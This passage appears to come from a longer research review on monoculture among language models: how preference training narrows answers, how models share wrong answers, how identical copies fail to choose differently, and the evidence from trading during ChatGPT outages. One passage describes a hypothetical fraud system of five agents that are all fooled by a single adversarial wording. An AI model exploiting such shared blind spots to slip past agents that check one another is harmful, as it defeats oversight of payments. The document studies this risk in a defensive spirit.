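Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to maximise can then be rewritten as:

β log Z − β Σ q(y) log[q(y) ÷ q\*(y)]

Only the second part depends on q. Its sum is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals q\*, so q\* is the best distribution. Ideal training therefore multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales.

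A small β makes this very sensitive to the reward. Kirk and colleagues used 0.05, so if one answer's reward is just 0.1 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows 7.4-fold. Slight differences in taste among raters can therefore become strong preferences in the model.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, add the idea that raters favour typical text, meaning text to which a base model gives a high probability. They treat the reward as the answer's real quality, u(y), plus a bonus for typicality, α log p(y). Substituting this into the formula for q\* gives:

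q\*(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. Whenever raters favour typical text at all, α is positive and the power is greater than one, so common answers gain probability and rare ones lose it, although none is better than the others.

Suppose three equally good answers start with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is twice β, so that the power is 3. The cubes of the shares are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which become about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05 when rescaled to sum to 1. The chance that two copies of the model agree rises from 38% to 64%. For one-token answers, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature to one third, except that the change is part of the model and is present even at a temperature of 1.

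How sharpening affects agreement between two different models depends on their initial preferences. Suppose a second laboratory's model has shares of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2 for the same answers. The same sharpening raises its agreement with the first model from 37% to 56%. If its shares are instead 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the two models have different favourites, and their agreement falls from 34% to 27%. Sharpening turns a weak shared preference into a strong one, but it can't explain why the models shared that preference to begin with.

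The derivation simplifies real training in two ways. It assumes that training reaches the best possible distribution, which it may not. It also uses the base model as the reference, while developers such as Kirk and colleagues penalise drift from the SFT model. With the SFT model as the reference, the formula multiplies that model's probabilities by a power of the base model's, so preference training would pull the assistant back towards whatever pretraining made likely.

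### Do raters favour typical text?

Zhang and colleagues tested their assumption on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, people tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another.

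Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, however. Typical text may be clearer or better organised, and raters could reward it for that. The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula to predict how much a model will narrow, because the researchers scored typicality per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The estimates are good evidence that raters favour typical text, but not that this preference accounts for most of the lost variety.

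### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues used the theory to develop a prompting method called verbalized sampling. A user who wants a joke about coffee asks for five jokes and the probability of each. Zhang and colleagues reason that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, whereas a model asked for a distribution gives a typical distribution, which contains several jokes.

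*Verbalized Sampling* reports tests on poems, stories and jokes, with 30 answers to each prompt. The scores below are average embedding distances between answers, as percentages.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Reasoning first, then five answers with probabilities | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

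Verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of jokes 3.01 with verbalized sampling and 1.83 without it. Variety increased 1.5 to 2 times as much in larger models as in smaller ones.

However, most of the improvement came from asking for several answers. Asking for a plain list achieved almost 90% of the gain for jokes and about 60% to 65% for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all possible answers. The request for probabilities may therefore matter less than the theory suggests.

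By Zhang and colleagues' measure, verbalized sampling recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. No prompt could bring back answers that post-training had erased, so many of the less typical answers must still be available. To make use of them, an agent's owner would need to have the software pick one item from the list at random, since agents that always choose the item with the highest probability could end up with the same answer again.

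### Likeness between laboratories

All this explains why one model repeats itself better than it explains why models from different companies give the same answers. Overlapping pretraining text is the obvious candidate, and the base models' shared preference for describing doubt as a shadow and language as a bridge supports it. But in a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that frequency in pretraining text isn't enough to predict convergence. In Parikh's census, how dominant a favourite word was and how common the word is were almost uncorrelated (0.08).

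With the chatbot opening, OLMo's base model compared time to a thief in 85% of its answers, but the sample answers that Fortier and colleagues give from its post-trained versions all compare it to a river. Llama's base model already preferred the river. Something in post-training, or in the wording of the request, apparently made the two families' answers more alike, but the experiments don't show what it was.

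Training on other models' output could produce shared defaults. OLMo 3 learned from the output of models made by Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI, so it could have picked up habits from all three companies' models. GPT models also judged some of the answer pairs used in the Instruct version's preference training, which could pass on their preferences as well as their writing habits. Nobody has measured how much of the similarity between different laboratories' models comes from this, and most large developers don't publish the data needed to do so.

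A favourite already present in a base model may still have come from a chatbot. Recent pretraining data includes web pages that language models wrote, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's base model converged so readily because it had seen more text resembling instructions and answers. Their experiments can show that a habit existed before post-training, but not whether the model learned it from people.

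## Do similar models make the same mistakes?

If ten agents all give the same wrong dose of a medicine, asking more of them won't reveal the mistake. Anyone who uses agents to check one another therefore needs to know how similar their errors are. Agreement does no harm when the agents all give the correct dose, or when they all pick the oak when asked to name a tree.

Overall agreement is a poor measure of whether models make the same mistakes, because accurate models agree mostly by being right. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly, with unrelated errors, are both right 81% of the time. For two models at 60%, the figure is 36%. Counting every match would make the more accurate pair look far more alike, even if neither pair tended to share mistakes. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping only the questions that both models got wrong and counting how often they gave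 the same wrong answer.

### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to two leaderboards, which rank models by their test scores. Both leaderboards use multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam for language models.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Matches expected by chance | Matches found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
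| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine, so chance matches are rarer. Nearly all pairs of models matched more often than chance on both leaderboards.

The chance baseline is low, though, because it assumes that models choose every wrong option equally often. Suppose one wrong option attracts 75% of wrong answers and the other two attract 15% and 10%. Two models that choose wrong answers independently at these rates will match about 60% of the time, which is the Helm figure. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others and that their measure ignores this. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, which one of them, Nikhil Garg, later wrote with two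 others, shows that estimates of monoculture can shrink to almost nothing under different assumptions.

This objection matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether shared training causes the errors, but less to someone relying on a second opinion, because a wrong answer that both models choose is equally harmful whatever the reason. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

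### Which models share the most errors?

Kim and colleagues also estimated how much each shared feature added to agreement on wrong answers. On Hugging Face, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points and having the same architecture, or basic design, added 7.6. On Helm, where many models' designs are secret, a shared company added only 2.2 points.

Accuracy had a separate effect. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often on Helm, and 5 points more often on Hugging Face, than two average models did. An owner who picks the best models from two different companies may therefore get less independence than expected.

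Better models may share more errors because the questions they still get wrong mostly have a very tempting wrong option. Mistakes in the answer key would have the same effect, since good models would agree on the right answer and the test would mark them wrong. Neither explanation requires the models to have become more alike in general.

Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

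### Can one person be rejected by every model?

To see how shared errors might affect job applicants, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When the firms used different language models, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same ranking, 75% would get none.

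Some of these applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so the 20% isn't a count of mistakes. The results changed when each firm could hire only one person, much as Peng and Garg's theory predicts. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms shared a model. Applying to 30 firms instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chances in that market, compared with a sevenfold increase under random rankings. The firms hired best when each used a recent model from one of five companies. Those models agreed with each other more than randomly selected models did, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

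In *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025), Gorecki and Hardt tested 50 language models, from small open ones to leading commercial ones, on six prediction tasks with four variations of the prompt. One task was to predict a person's income from census details such as age, occupation and working hours. If two models are both wrong about a person in a yes-or-no prediction like this, they must have given the same answer, so the useful measure is how often they are wrong about the same people.

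The researchers weighed monoculture against an apparently opposite concern, model multiplicity, in which equally accurate models disagree so much that a person's result depends on which one a firm uses. Accuracy alone can't show which is happening. Two models that are each correct for 80% of people could agree on everyone or disagree on as many as 40% of people. According to the project's code page, socialfoundations' *Monoculture and Multiplicity*, the comparison keeps only models within five percentage points of the best accuracy, so that the disagreement doesn't come from weak models.

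Gorecki and Hardt found that the models were similar but rarely all rejected the same person. These findings are compatible because it takes only one model accepting a person for them not to be rejected by all. The rate of rejection by every firm was probably higher in Kim and colleagues' simulation because each firm rejected three quarters of applicants.

Changing the prompt also made a single model's predictions vary somewhat. The code has settings for the layout, order and level of detail of the facts about a person. Varying the prompt gives an applicant another chance, but not necessarily a better judgement. If reordering the same facts reverses a decision, the model had little basis for either answer.

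### How many independent agents is a group worth?

The value of asking several agents depends on the correlation between their errors, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. Suppose n agents estimate a quantity, and each one's error has variance σ². The variance of their average is:

(σ² ÷ n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With m independent agents, it would be σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents that would do as well as the group:

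m = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) uses this effective number for groups of language-model agents. The number follows from the variance formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026). Ten agents with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent agents (10 ÷ 5.5). As the number of agents, n, grows, the effective number, m, approaches 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, a group of any size is therefore equivalent to at most 2 independent agents.

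| Agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Upper limit | None | 10 | 2 | 1.25 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between agents' errors makes a hundred agents only about as useful as nine whose errors are independent. At higher correlations, almost all the benefit comes from the first two or three agents.

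The 60% from Helm measures how often two models give the same wrong answer once both have failed, so it can't be used as ρ, which depends on how often they fail together. Spiro (2026) provides a more suitable figure, from forecasts on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes are now known. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. In Kim and colleagues' résumé test, the correlation was about 0.65 for typical models from different companies, so 20 of them would be equivalent to about 1.5 independent models.

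Both correlations probably overstate how many avoidable mistakes the models share. Two excellent forecasters who both give an event a 70% chance will both be off by 70 points if it doesn't happen, even though neither made an avoidable mistake. Similarly, Kim and colleagues measured every model's error against the same human rating, so an odd rating would make all the models appear to err in the same direction. Judging whether 0.77 is unusually high would require having a group of human experts answer the same questions.

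### Voting

The effective number describes how much an average varies, not how often a vote is right. Suppose an agent answers 100 yes-or-no questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on each of the first 70, a 60% chance on each of the next 20, and a 15% chance on each of the last 10, so on average it gets 80 right. If many copies vote, the more likely answer to each question almost always wins, so the group gets the first 90 right and the last 10 wrong.

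The correlation between the copies' errors in this example is about 0.41, so no number of copies is equivalent to more than 2.4 independent agents. Voting still halves the error rate. It can't do better because, as *Multi-agent Scaling* explains, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right as copies are added. On the last ten questions, voting lowers accuracy, since a single copy would sometimes have been right.

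A similar limit applies to agents that aren't copies but still have something in common. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) gives the error rate that remains however many of them vote:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) ÷ √ρ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, p is the chance that one agent is right, and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores that determine the agents' votes. ρ is higher than the correlation between the errors themselves. If each agent is right 90% of the time and ρ is 0.5, the error rate of the vote starts at 10% with one agent and approaches 3.5% as more are added. With independent agents, it would approach zero.

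In the Colombian law test, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The paper concludes that voting doesn't help, but an owner can identify the best model only by testing the models on questions with known answers. The paper also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and takes this as evidence that the group had knowledge that voting didn't use. This is weak evidence, because if 15 people guessed at random on questions with four options, at least one would be right on about 98.7% of them.

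Voting tends to work better when there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose 40% of agents solve a problem correctly and the rest are spread evenly over ten different wrong answers. The right answer wins easily, even though most agents are wrong. Multiple-choice tests offer only a few wrong answers, so they may exaggerate how often agents would agree on a wrong answer to an open question.

### Checking another agent's work

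Correlated errors are especially harmful when one agent approves another's work. Suppose two agents each overlook 10% of fraudulent payments, and a payment goes through only if both approve it. If their errors are independent, 1% of fraudulent payments get through. In general, the chance that both agents miss the same fraudulent payment is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is now the chance that one agent misses it. When ρ is 0.5, that chance is 5.5%, so the second agent catches only 45% of the frauds that the first missed, instead of 90%.

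When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others, weaker models scored higher than they deserved, because the grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Some graders especially inflated the scores of models from their own company. Stronger models scored lower than they deserved, because the grader marked their right answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong.

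### The warning of "monoculture collapse"

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) use the term "monoculture collapse" for agents on similar models failing on the same inputs. They treat this common-cause failure separately from conformity bias, their term for errors that spread among agents through social influence. They wrote their report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, to advise organisations that run several agents under common control.

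The report gives a hypothetical example of a bank's fraud-detection system with five specialised agents, all adapted from one model. Criminals find wording that the model misreads, so all five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree.

Gradient Institute's 2026 follow-up, *Scaling Sameness*, describes the institute's earlier concern as largely theoretical and argues that evidence has begun to confirm it. It cites Kim and colleagues' work, including the 60% agreement and the higher correlation among accurate models. Those results show that models often choose the same wrong answer in an exam, but they don't confirm the warnings that a working group of agents could fail together or that one malicious prompt could defeat all of them at once.

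The follow-up recommends treating unanimity in new or ambiguous situations as a possible warning sign, and adding checks that work differently, such as human review or fixed rules. The second suggestion is easier to apply because agents also agree unanimously on most easy questions, so unanimity alone would raise many false alarms.

### Tests on programs written by agents

The closest evidence on agents that carry out tasks comes from programming. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most of the programs produce. The method works best if the teams make different mistakes. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 human programmers at two universities worked without contact, but their programs still failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

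*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 23 models, five coding tools (including Claude Code and Cursor) and three programming languages. Its 69 combinations produced 48 programs that passed 200 initial tests. Each program was then run on a million random inputs, and 27 never failed. At least two programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

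Many of the failures came from one geometry mistake. The program had to decide whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Several agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The same mistake appeared in programs written by different companies' tools and in all three languages.

Using a different tool reduced shared failures in some cases, but identical failure was still the most common result. Among pairs made with different tools, where both programs had some failures, 87 of 158 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, while 50 (32%) showed no positive correlation between their failures. Among pairs made with the same tool, 34 of 52 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs and 6 (12%) showed no positive correlation.

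Ron and colleagues then had every possible group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. But a single program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the average of 387, and voting easily removes one bad program's failures. Most of the groups that never failed contained at least two programs that never failed, which guarantees a perfect vote. Among the 7,000 groups without two such programs, about 22% never failed. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419, so voting usually removed the shared mistake completely or hardly reduced it.

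*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of problems, but prompted the models directly instead of using agents. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. On average, a single program was fully correct 88% of the time, and a vote among five programs raised this to 91%. That gain was 44% of what voting would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all five, the figure was only 24%.

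Groups of five programs from one model were correct 94% of the time, compared with 91% for mixed groups, probably because strong models supplied more of the single-model groups. A group can therefore be reliable even if voting adds little. Asking models for unconventional solutions made almost no difference to whether their programs failed the same tests.

Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models failed less like other models, which is the opposite of Kim and colleagues' result. On Nogueira and colleagues' scale, two programs score 0 if they share no more failures than expected by chance and, when there are ten tests, 3 if they fail exactly the same ones. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.80 together, while two weaker models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, scored 2.40. The results may differ because Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong choices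 from a short list, whereas Nogueira and colleagues counted programs' failures on the same tests, even if their wrong outputs differed.

Some agent failures may also be too random for copies of a model to share. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examined 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks with software tools three times. It argues that many failures happen because random choices lead the same model to use different tools on different runs, not because the model lacks the ability. If so, a second copy might well complete a task that the first one failed.

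## Can copies of one model choose differently when they need to?

Agents searching a forest for a missing hiker should each take a different area, while agents arranging a meeting should all settle on the same time. Sharing a model ought to make the meeting easier to arrange and the search harder to divide up. How much this matters depends on whether the copies can choose more or less alike when they have a reason to.

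### Matching and differing

Two games illustrate the problem. In both, two players each choose one of n options without communicating. They win the matching game if they choose the same option and the differing game if they choose different ones. A player who chooses uniformly at random wins the matching game 1/n of the time and the differing game (n − 1)/n of the time, whatever the other player does. Those rates are about 33% and 67% with three options, and about 4% and 96% with the 26 letters of the alphabet. Ballestero and colleagues prove that no strategy can guarantee a higher rate in either game.

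Players who choose uniformly at random among three answers differ about 67% of the time, but copies of a model differ less often because they don't choose uniformly. Two copies that answer A, B and C with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 differ only 34% of the time. They match 66% of the time, twice as often as random players.

Two copies given the same prompt choose different options with probability 1 − Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the model's probability of choosing option i. This is highest when all n options are equally likely, so copies differ with probability at most (n − 1)/n. Two agents with different distributions can exceed this limit, and they differ every time if one always chooses A and the other always chooses B. At a temperature of 0, a model always gives its most likely answer, so its copies win every game that requires them to match and lose every game that requires them to differ.

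Avoiding the obvious answer is of limited help, because the other copy avoids it too. If both copies drop A and choose evenly between B and C, they differ half the time, less often than if they chose at random among all three. If both decide that C is the cleverest choice and pick it 90% of the time, they differ only 18% of the time, which is worse than if they had not reasoned about the choice at all.

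### What 16 models and 301 people did

Ballestero and colleagues had 16 language models and 301 Americans play these games in November 2025. They used 12 open-ended requests, such as to name a city, a colour, a disease or a positive number. In a condition called picking, players only had to give a valid answer, so nobody gained by matching or differing. Each person took part in one condition and could earn a one-dollar bonus. Each model answered every request 50 times per condition, in separate conversations. In the two games, the researchers told each model that the other player was another language model and promised it a reward for winning.

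| Agreement rate | Picking | Matching pays | Differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 3.5% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The picking condition measures what Ballestero and colleagues call primary algorithmic monoculture, which is how similarly agents choose when they have no reason to match or differ. Copies agreed about four times as often as people. Strategic algorithmic monoculture is how agents adjust that similarity when they are rewarded for matching or differing. Both people and models adjusted in the right direction, but the models started out so similar that they were far better than people at matching and far worse at differing, a game that copies lost 27% of the time.

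The models did more than repeat their usual favourites when matching was rewarded. Asked for a positive number, they chose 1 in only 5.8% of answers in the picking condition but in 78.8% in the matching game, apparently because 1 would stand out to any player. People did something similar with months. Their most common answer in the matching game was November, when the experiment took place, while the models' was January.

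The prompts for both games included an instruction to think thoroughly, but the picking prompt didn't, so some of the difference between picking and the games could come from extra reasoning instead of the reward. The comparison between the two games doesn't have this problem, because their prompts differ only in what wins.

Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 65% of the time when picking, 75% when matching was rewarded and 11% when differing was rewarded. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 92%, 92% and 93%, so the rewards made almost no difference. Copies of Claude 4 Sonnet agreed less often when matching was rewarded (79%) than when it wasn't (89%), perhaps because thinking about the other player led some of them away from an answer they would all have given anyway.

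### Why the copies failed to differ

When rewarded for differing, the models mostly chose less obvious answers, but they often chose the same ones. Q made up 32.7% of their letters, and September made up 29.8% of their months. Kyoto and Ulaanbaatar each made up 16.6% of their cities, while Oslo, the city people chose most often, made up only 3.3% of people's answers.

Another model sorted the models' written reasoning into categories. Most of it was about finding an obscure answer or guessing which obscure answers the other player would consider. This is sensible against an opponent who thinks differently, but a copy is likely to reason the same way and choose the same obscure answer, such as Ulaanbaatar.

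The models could produce alternatives. Ballestero and colleagues asked each one to list 100 valid answers, or all of them for letters and months, and then choose one from the list at random. Copies of the same model that did this agreed 12% of the time, and different models agreed 4% of the time. Truly random choices from such lists would agree about 2% of the time on average, so the models still chose some answers on their lists more often than others. An ordinary program could make the choice truly random.

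Pairing different models worked slightly better than asking copies to use a list, with 9% agreement instead of 12%. Compared with pairing copies, pairing different models lowered the agreement rate by about a third in the picking condition, but by two thirds when the goal was to differ. Models that share an obvious answer don't necessarily share the less obvious ones. However, pairs that agreed more often when picking also tended to agree more often in both games, so default similarity still partly predicts how a pair will do.

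The researchers tried three other changes:

- **Temperature.** They reran the experiment on ten models at the lowest and highest settings available. The lowest temperatures raised agreement in every condition. The highest lowered it, but by too little to distinguish from chance. People were still better at differing and worse at matching at either extreme.
- **Knowing the partner.** Telling a model that it faced an identical copy changed agreement by only about two percentage points on average, in the helpful direction in both games, and this too could be chance. Models that don't write out reasoning first did improve clearly at differing. Saying that the partner was a person had no clear effect.
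- **Personas.** Fourteen models answered on behalf of 50 people, described by age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education. This made their agreement rates more like those of people, but they remained significantly worse at differing. For pairs drawn from all the models, personas made matching harder without making differing easier.

The personas in the experiment were much shorter than a full persona file, and all 16 models date from 2025 or earlier. Reasoning models were better at choosing differently than the others, so the most recent models may do better still. But nothing in the experiment suggests that understanding the game is enough. To choose differently, two copies need real randomness or some difference between them.

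### How identical learners can get stuck

Learning from experience may not lead identical agents to choose differently, even when repeated collisions give them reason to change. Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues prove in *The Symmetry Trap* that learners that start out identical can stay identical and settle on a poor result.

A differing game with two options shows how. Let p and q be the two agents' probabilities of choosing A. They win with probability:

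p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

Suppose each agent learns by repeatedly adjusting its own probability slightly to raise their chance of winning. The slope is 1 − 2q for the first agent and 1 − 2p for the other. If both start with a 0.8 probability of choosing A, both slopes are −0.6, so both probabilities fall by the same amount. They remain equal at every later step, and learning stops when both reach 0.5, where the slopes are zero. The chance of winning rises from 32% to 50% and stays there, although the agents would win every time if one always chose A and the other always chose B.

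A tiny difference between p and q would be enough to move the agents away from this resting point. With p at 0.51 and q at 0.49, the slopes are 0.02 and −0.02, so p rises and q falls until the agents make opposite choices. Mathematicians call this kind of resting point a saddle point, because agents move toward it if they are exactly equal and away from it if they aren't.

Karuturi and colleagues prove the result for symmetric games in which players gain by making different choices. They call the loss from getting stuck the Price of Monoculture, and they derive the minimum difference between agents needed to escape. Their experiments with simple learning programs, competing firms and language models support the theory. The language models repeatedly played Hawk–Dove, a game in which two players compete for a prize and both do badly if both fight.

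The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the game looks the same to both agents, that they start with identical parameters, and that they learn by following gradients (the slopes in the example). If each agent learned from its own random sample of games, their updates would soon differ slightly, and in the two-option game any difference grows. The trap is more realistic when a developer trains one set of parameters and gives it to every agent, because their parameters then can't diverge.

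Most deployed agents don't update their parameters, so their behavior can change only through what their prompts contain, such as a record of earlier rounds. Two copies with such records could keep choosing differently once they had done so by chance. If one said A and the other B, each could repeat its own choice in later rounds. The players in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment had no earlier rounds to use.

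Identical behaviour can also be risky in games that reward it. *The Clone Game* shows that a population whose agents all make the same choice can earn the highest possible total, with no agent able to do better by changing its choice, and still be vulnerable to a single attack that works on every agent. The usual measures of success in a game would not detect this weakness.

### Repeated matching in groups

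Memory also affects what happens when agents are rewarded for matching. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of agents that all ran on the same model. At each step, two random members each chose one of two words. They gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't, and then each saw the other's choice. An agent's prompt described at most its last five rounds and included nothing about the rest of the group.

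Calling a model for every choice would have been too slow for large groups. But with two words and up to five remembered rounds, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers therefore recorded how likely the model was to choose each word given each memory, and simulated the groups from those records. Simulations that called the models directly gave very similar results.

Researchers tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B on eleven pairs of words associated with social bias, such as "man" and "woman". In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened agents' initial preferences. It also created preferences where agents had none. Agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" settled on "African" more often than not. Sometimes the group reversed the agents' preference. A single Llama agent favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six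 or more tended to settle on "gay".

Models with similar individual preferences can also lead groups to opposite results. All four models began with nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but the Phi-4 and QwQ-32B groups converged on "her", while the GPT-4o and Llama groups converged on "his".

A reversal is possible because an agent's first choice is separate from how it reacts to failure. Suppose two thirds of a group start with word A. After a mismatch, agents that said A switch to B 30% of the time, while those that said B switch to A only 10% of the time. Every mismatch involves one agent of each kind, so on average it moves the group towards B. A group of three still settles on A about a quarter of the time by chance. A group of 30 with the same starting shares does so less than once in 500,000 attempts.

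In much the same way, larger groups in the study were more predictable. The table shows how often GPT-4o groups that reached agreement settled on "African" instead of "White".

| Agents in the group | Settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The group size at which the result became certain varied widely. Two agents were enough when Llama agents chose between "short" and "tall", while QwQ-32B agents choosing between "Black" and "White" needed about 10,000. Flint and colleagues also analysed an infinitely large group mathematically. For most pairs, either only one word was a stable end point, or both were but the group's starting position led to only one of them. In two cases, "old" against "young" and "less" against "more", large Llama groups never settled, although every agent ran on the same model and gained by matching.

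A developer who tests one agent can therefore miss a bias that appears only in a group, or expect one that the group will reverse. Agents in these groups reach agreement through social influence, by responding to their partners' choices, but the shared model determines how they respond.

The setting was very simple, since any agent could meet any other, agents had only two words to choose from, and no group mixed models. The prompt also asked the model to predict what "Player 1" would do, which may differ from what the model would do as a player. When agents gave short reasons for their choices, new biases still appeared and grew with the size of the group, but the researchers say that reversals need more testing.

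### Evidence from markets

Financial markets offer a test outside the laboratory, because traders who all make the same trade can move prices against themselves. Ballestero and colleagues cite *When AI Fails*, a 2026 working paper by Cao, Wang and Yang, as field evidence that access to generative AI has led to algorithmic monoculture in cryptocurrency markets. The paper treats outages of AI services as a natural experiment. Traders don't decide when outages happen, so this shows the effect of access better than comparing people who use AI with people who don't. It is less good at explaining that effect, because an outage removes help with research and programming as well as a common source of opinions.

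*AIDA* (2026), a registry of 5,868 AI outages, suggests that AI help with programming matters a great deal in these markets. On Base, a network built on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, operators created 76% as many new trading bots as normal during OpenAI outages (margin of error 59% to 99%). Bots that were already running kept trading as usual. They apparently don't need to consult the offline model, so we can learn little from outages about how they make decisions. Bots could still behave alike because one model wrote similar code for many of them, but an outage wouldn't reveal that.

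The stock market provides more direct evidence. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) studied 21 ChatGPT outages that overlapped with American trading hours in 2023 and 2024. For 2,340 stocks popular with small investors, it compared each five-minute interval during an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Small investors made 6.3% fewer trades in these stocks during outages. Repeating the comparison as if the outages had happened a day earlier showed no clear effect.

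Stocks also moved together less during outages. The strongest common movement among stocks explained 11.4% of the variation in returns, compared with 17.0% at normal times. The market-wide part of volatility fell by 27.5%, and the firm-specific part by 12.1%. He concludes that ChatGPT makes small investors' beliefs more alike, so their errors no longer cancel out. ChatGPT would be a common cause here, since the investors need not know what others are doing.

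The outages provide fairly good evidence that ChatGPT affected trading. Most of the known causes were technical faults unrelated to the market, and excluding days with major economic announcements hardly changed the fall in trading. But 21 events are a small basis for conclusions about the whole market, and the evidence that ChatGPT gave investors similar opinions is indirect. The study uses unusual trading volume as a proxy for disagreement, and has no record of what anyone asked ChatGPT, what it answered or which accounts used it.

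During ChatGPT outages, the gap between investors' purchases and sales fluctuated more but showed no clear change in size. If ChatGPT had led investors to trade in the same direction, the gap should have shrunk. Fewer trades by small investors might also reduce common price movements even if ChatGPT had given each of them different advice.

Other evidence is mixed. He cites work by Even-Tov and colleagues, which found that Italy's temporary ban of ChatGPT made the holdings within investors' portfolios more correlated and the portfolios more volatile. We might expect losing a shared adviser to reduce correlation, but stocks within a portfolio can move together without different investors thinking alike.

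Sharing a language model can bring benefits and harms at once. In the theoretical model of *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption*, traders who use language models bring better information to the market but also have more errors in common. Prices become more accurate as the first traders adopt language models, then less accurate as use spreads further. The investors in the outage data could ignore ChatGPT's answers, but that check disappears when an agent places the trades itself.

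## How far can personas and instructions separate agents on the same model?

Copies of a model need some difference to choose differently. An owner can most easily supply one through a persona file, operating rules or a memory. Since these change only the prompt, how far they separate two agents depends on the request. A line asking for short sentences will affect the length of nearly every answer, but it may not change which of two medicines the agent recommends.

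### When the persona drops out of the prompt

A model keeps no internal state between calls (*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, 2026), so the software has to supply the agent's identity each time. The framework in *SemaClaw* (2026) inserts an identity file, SOUL.md, at every call, separately from the agent's memory.

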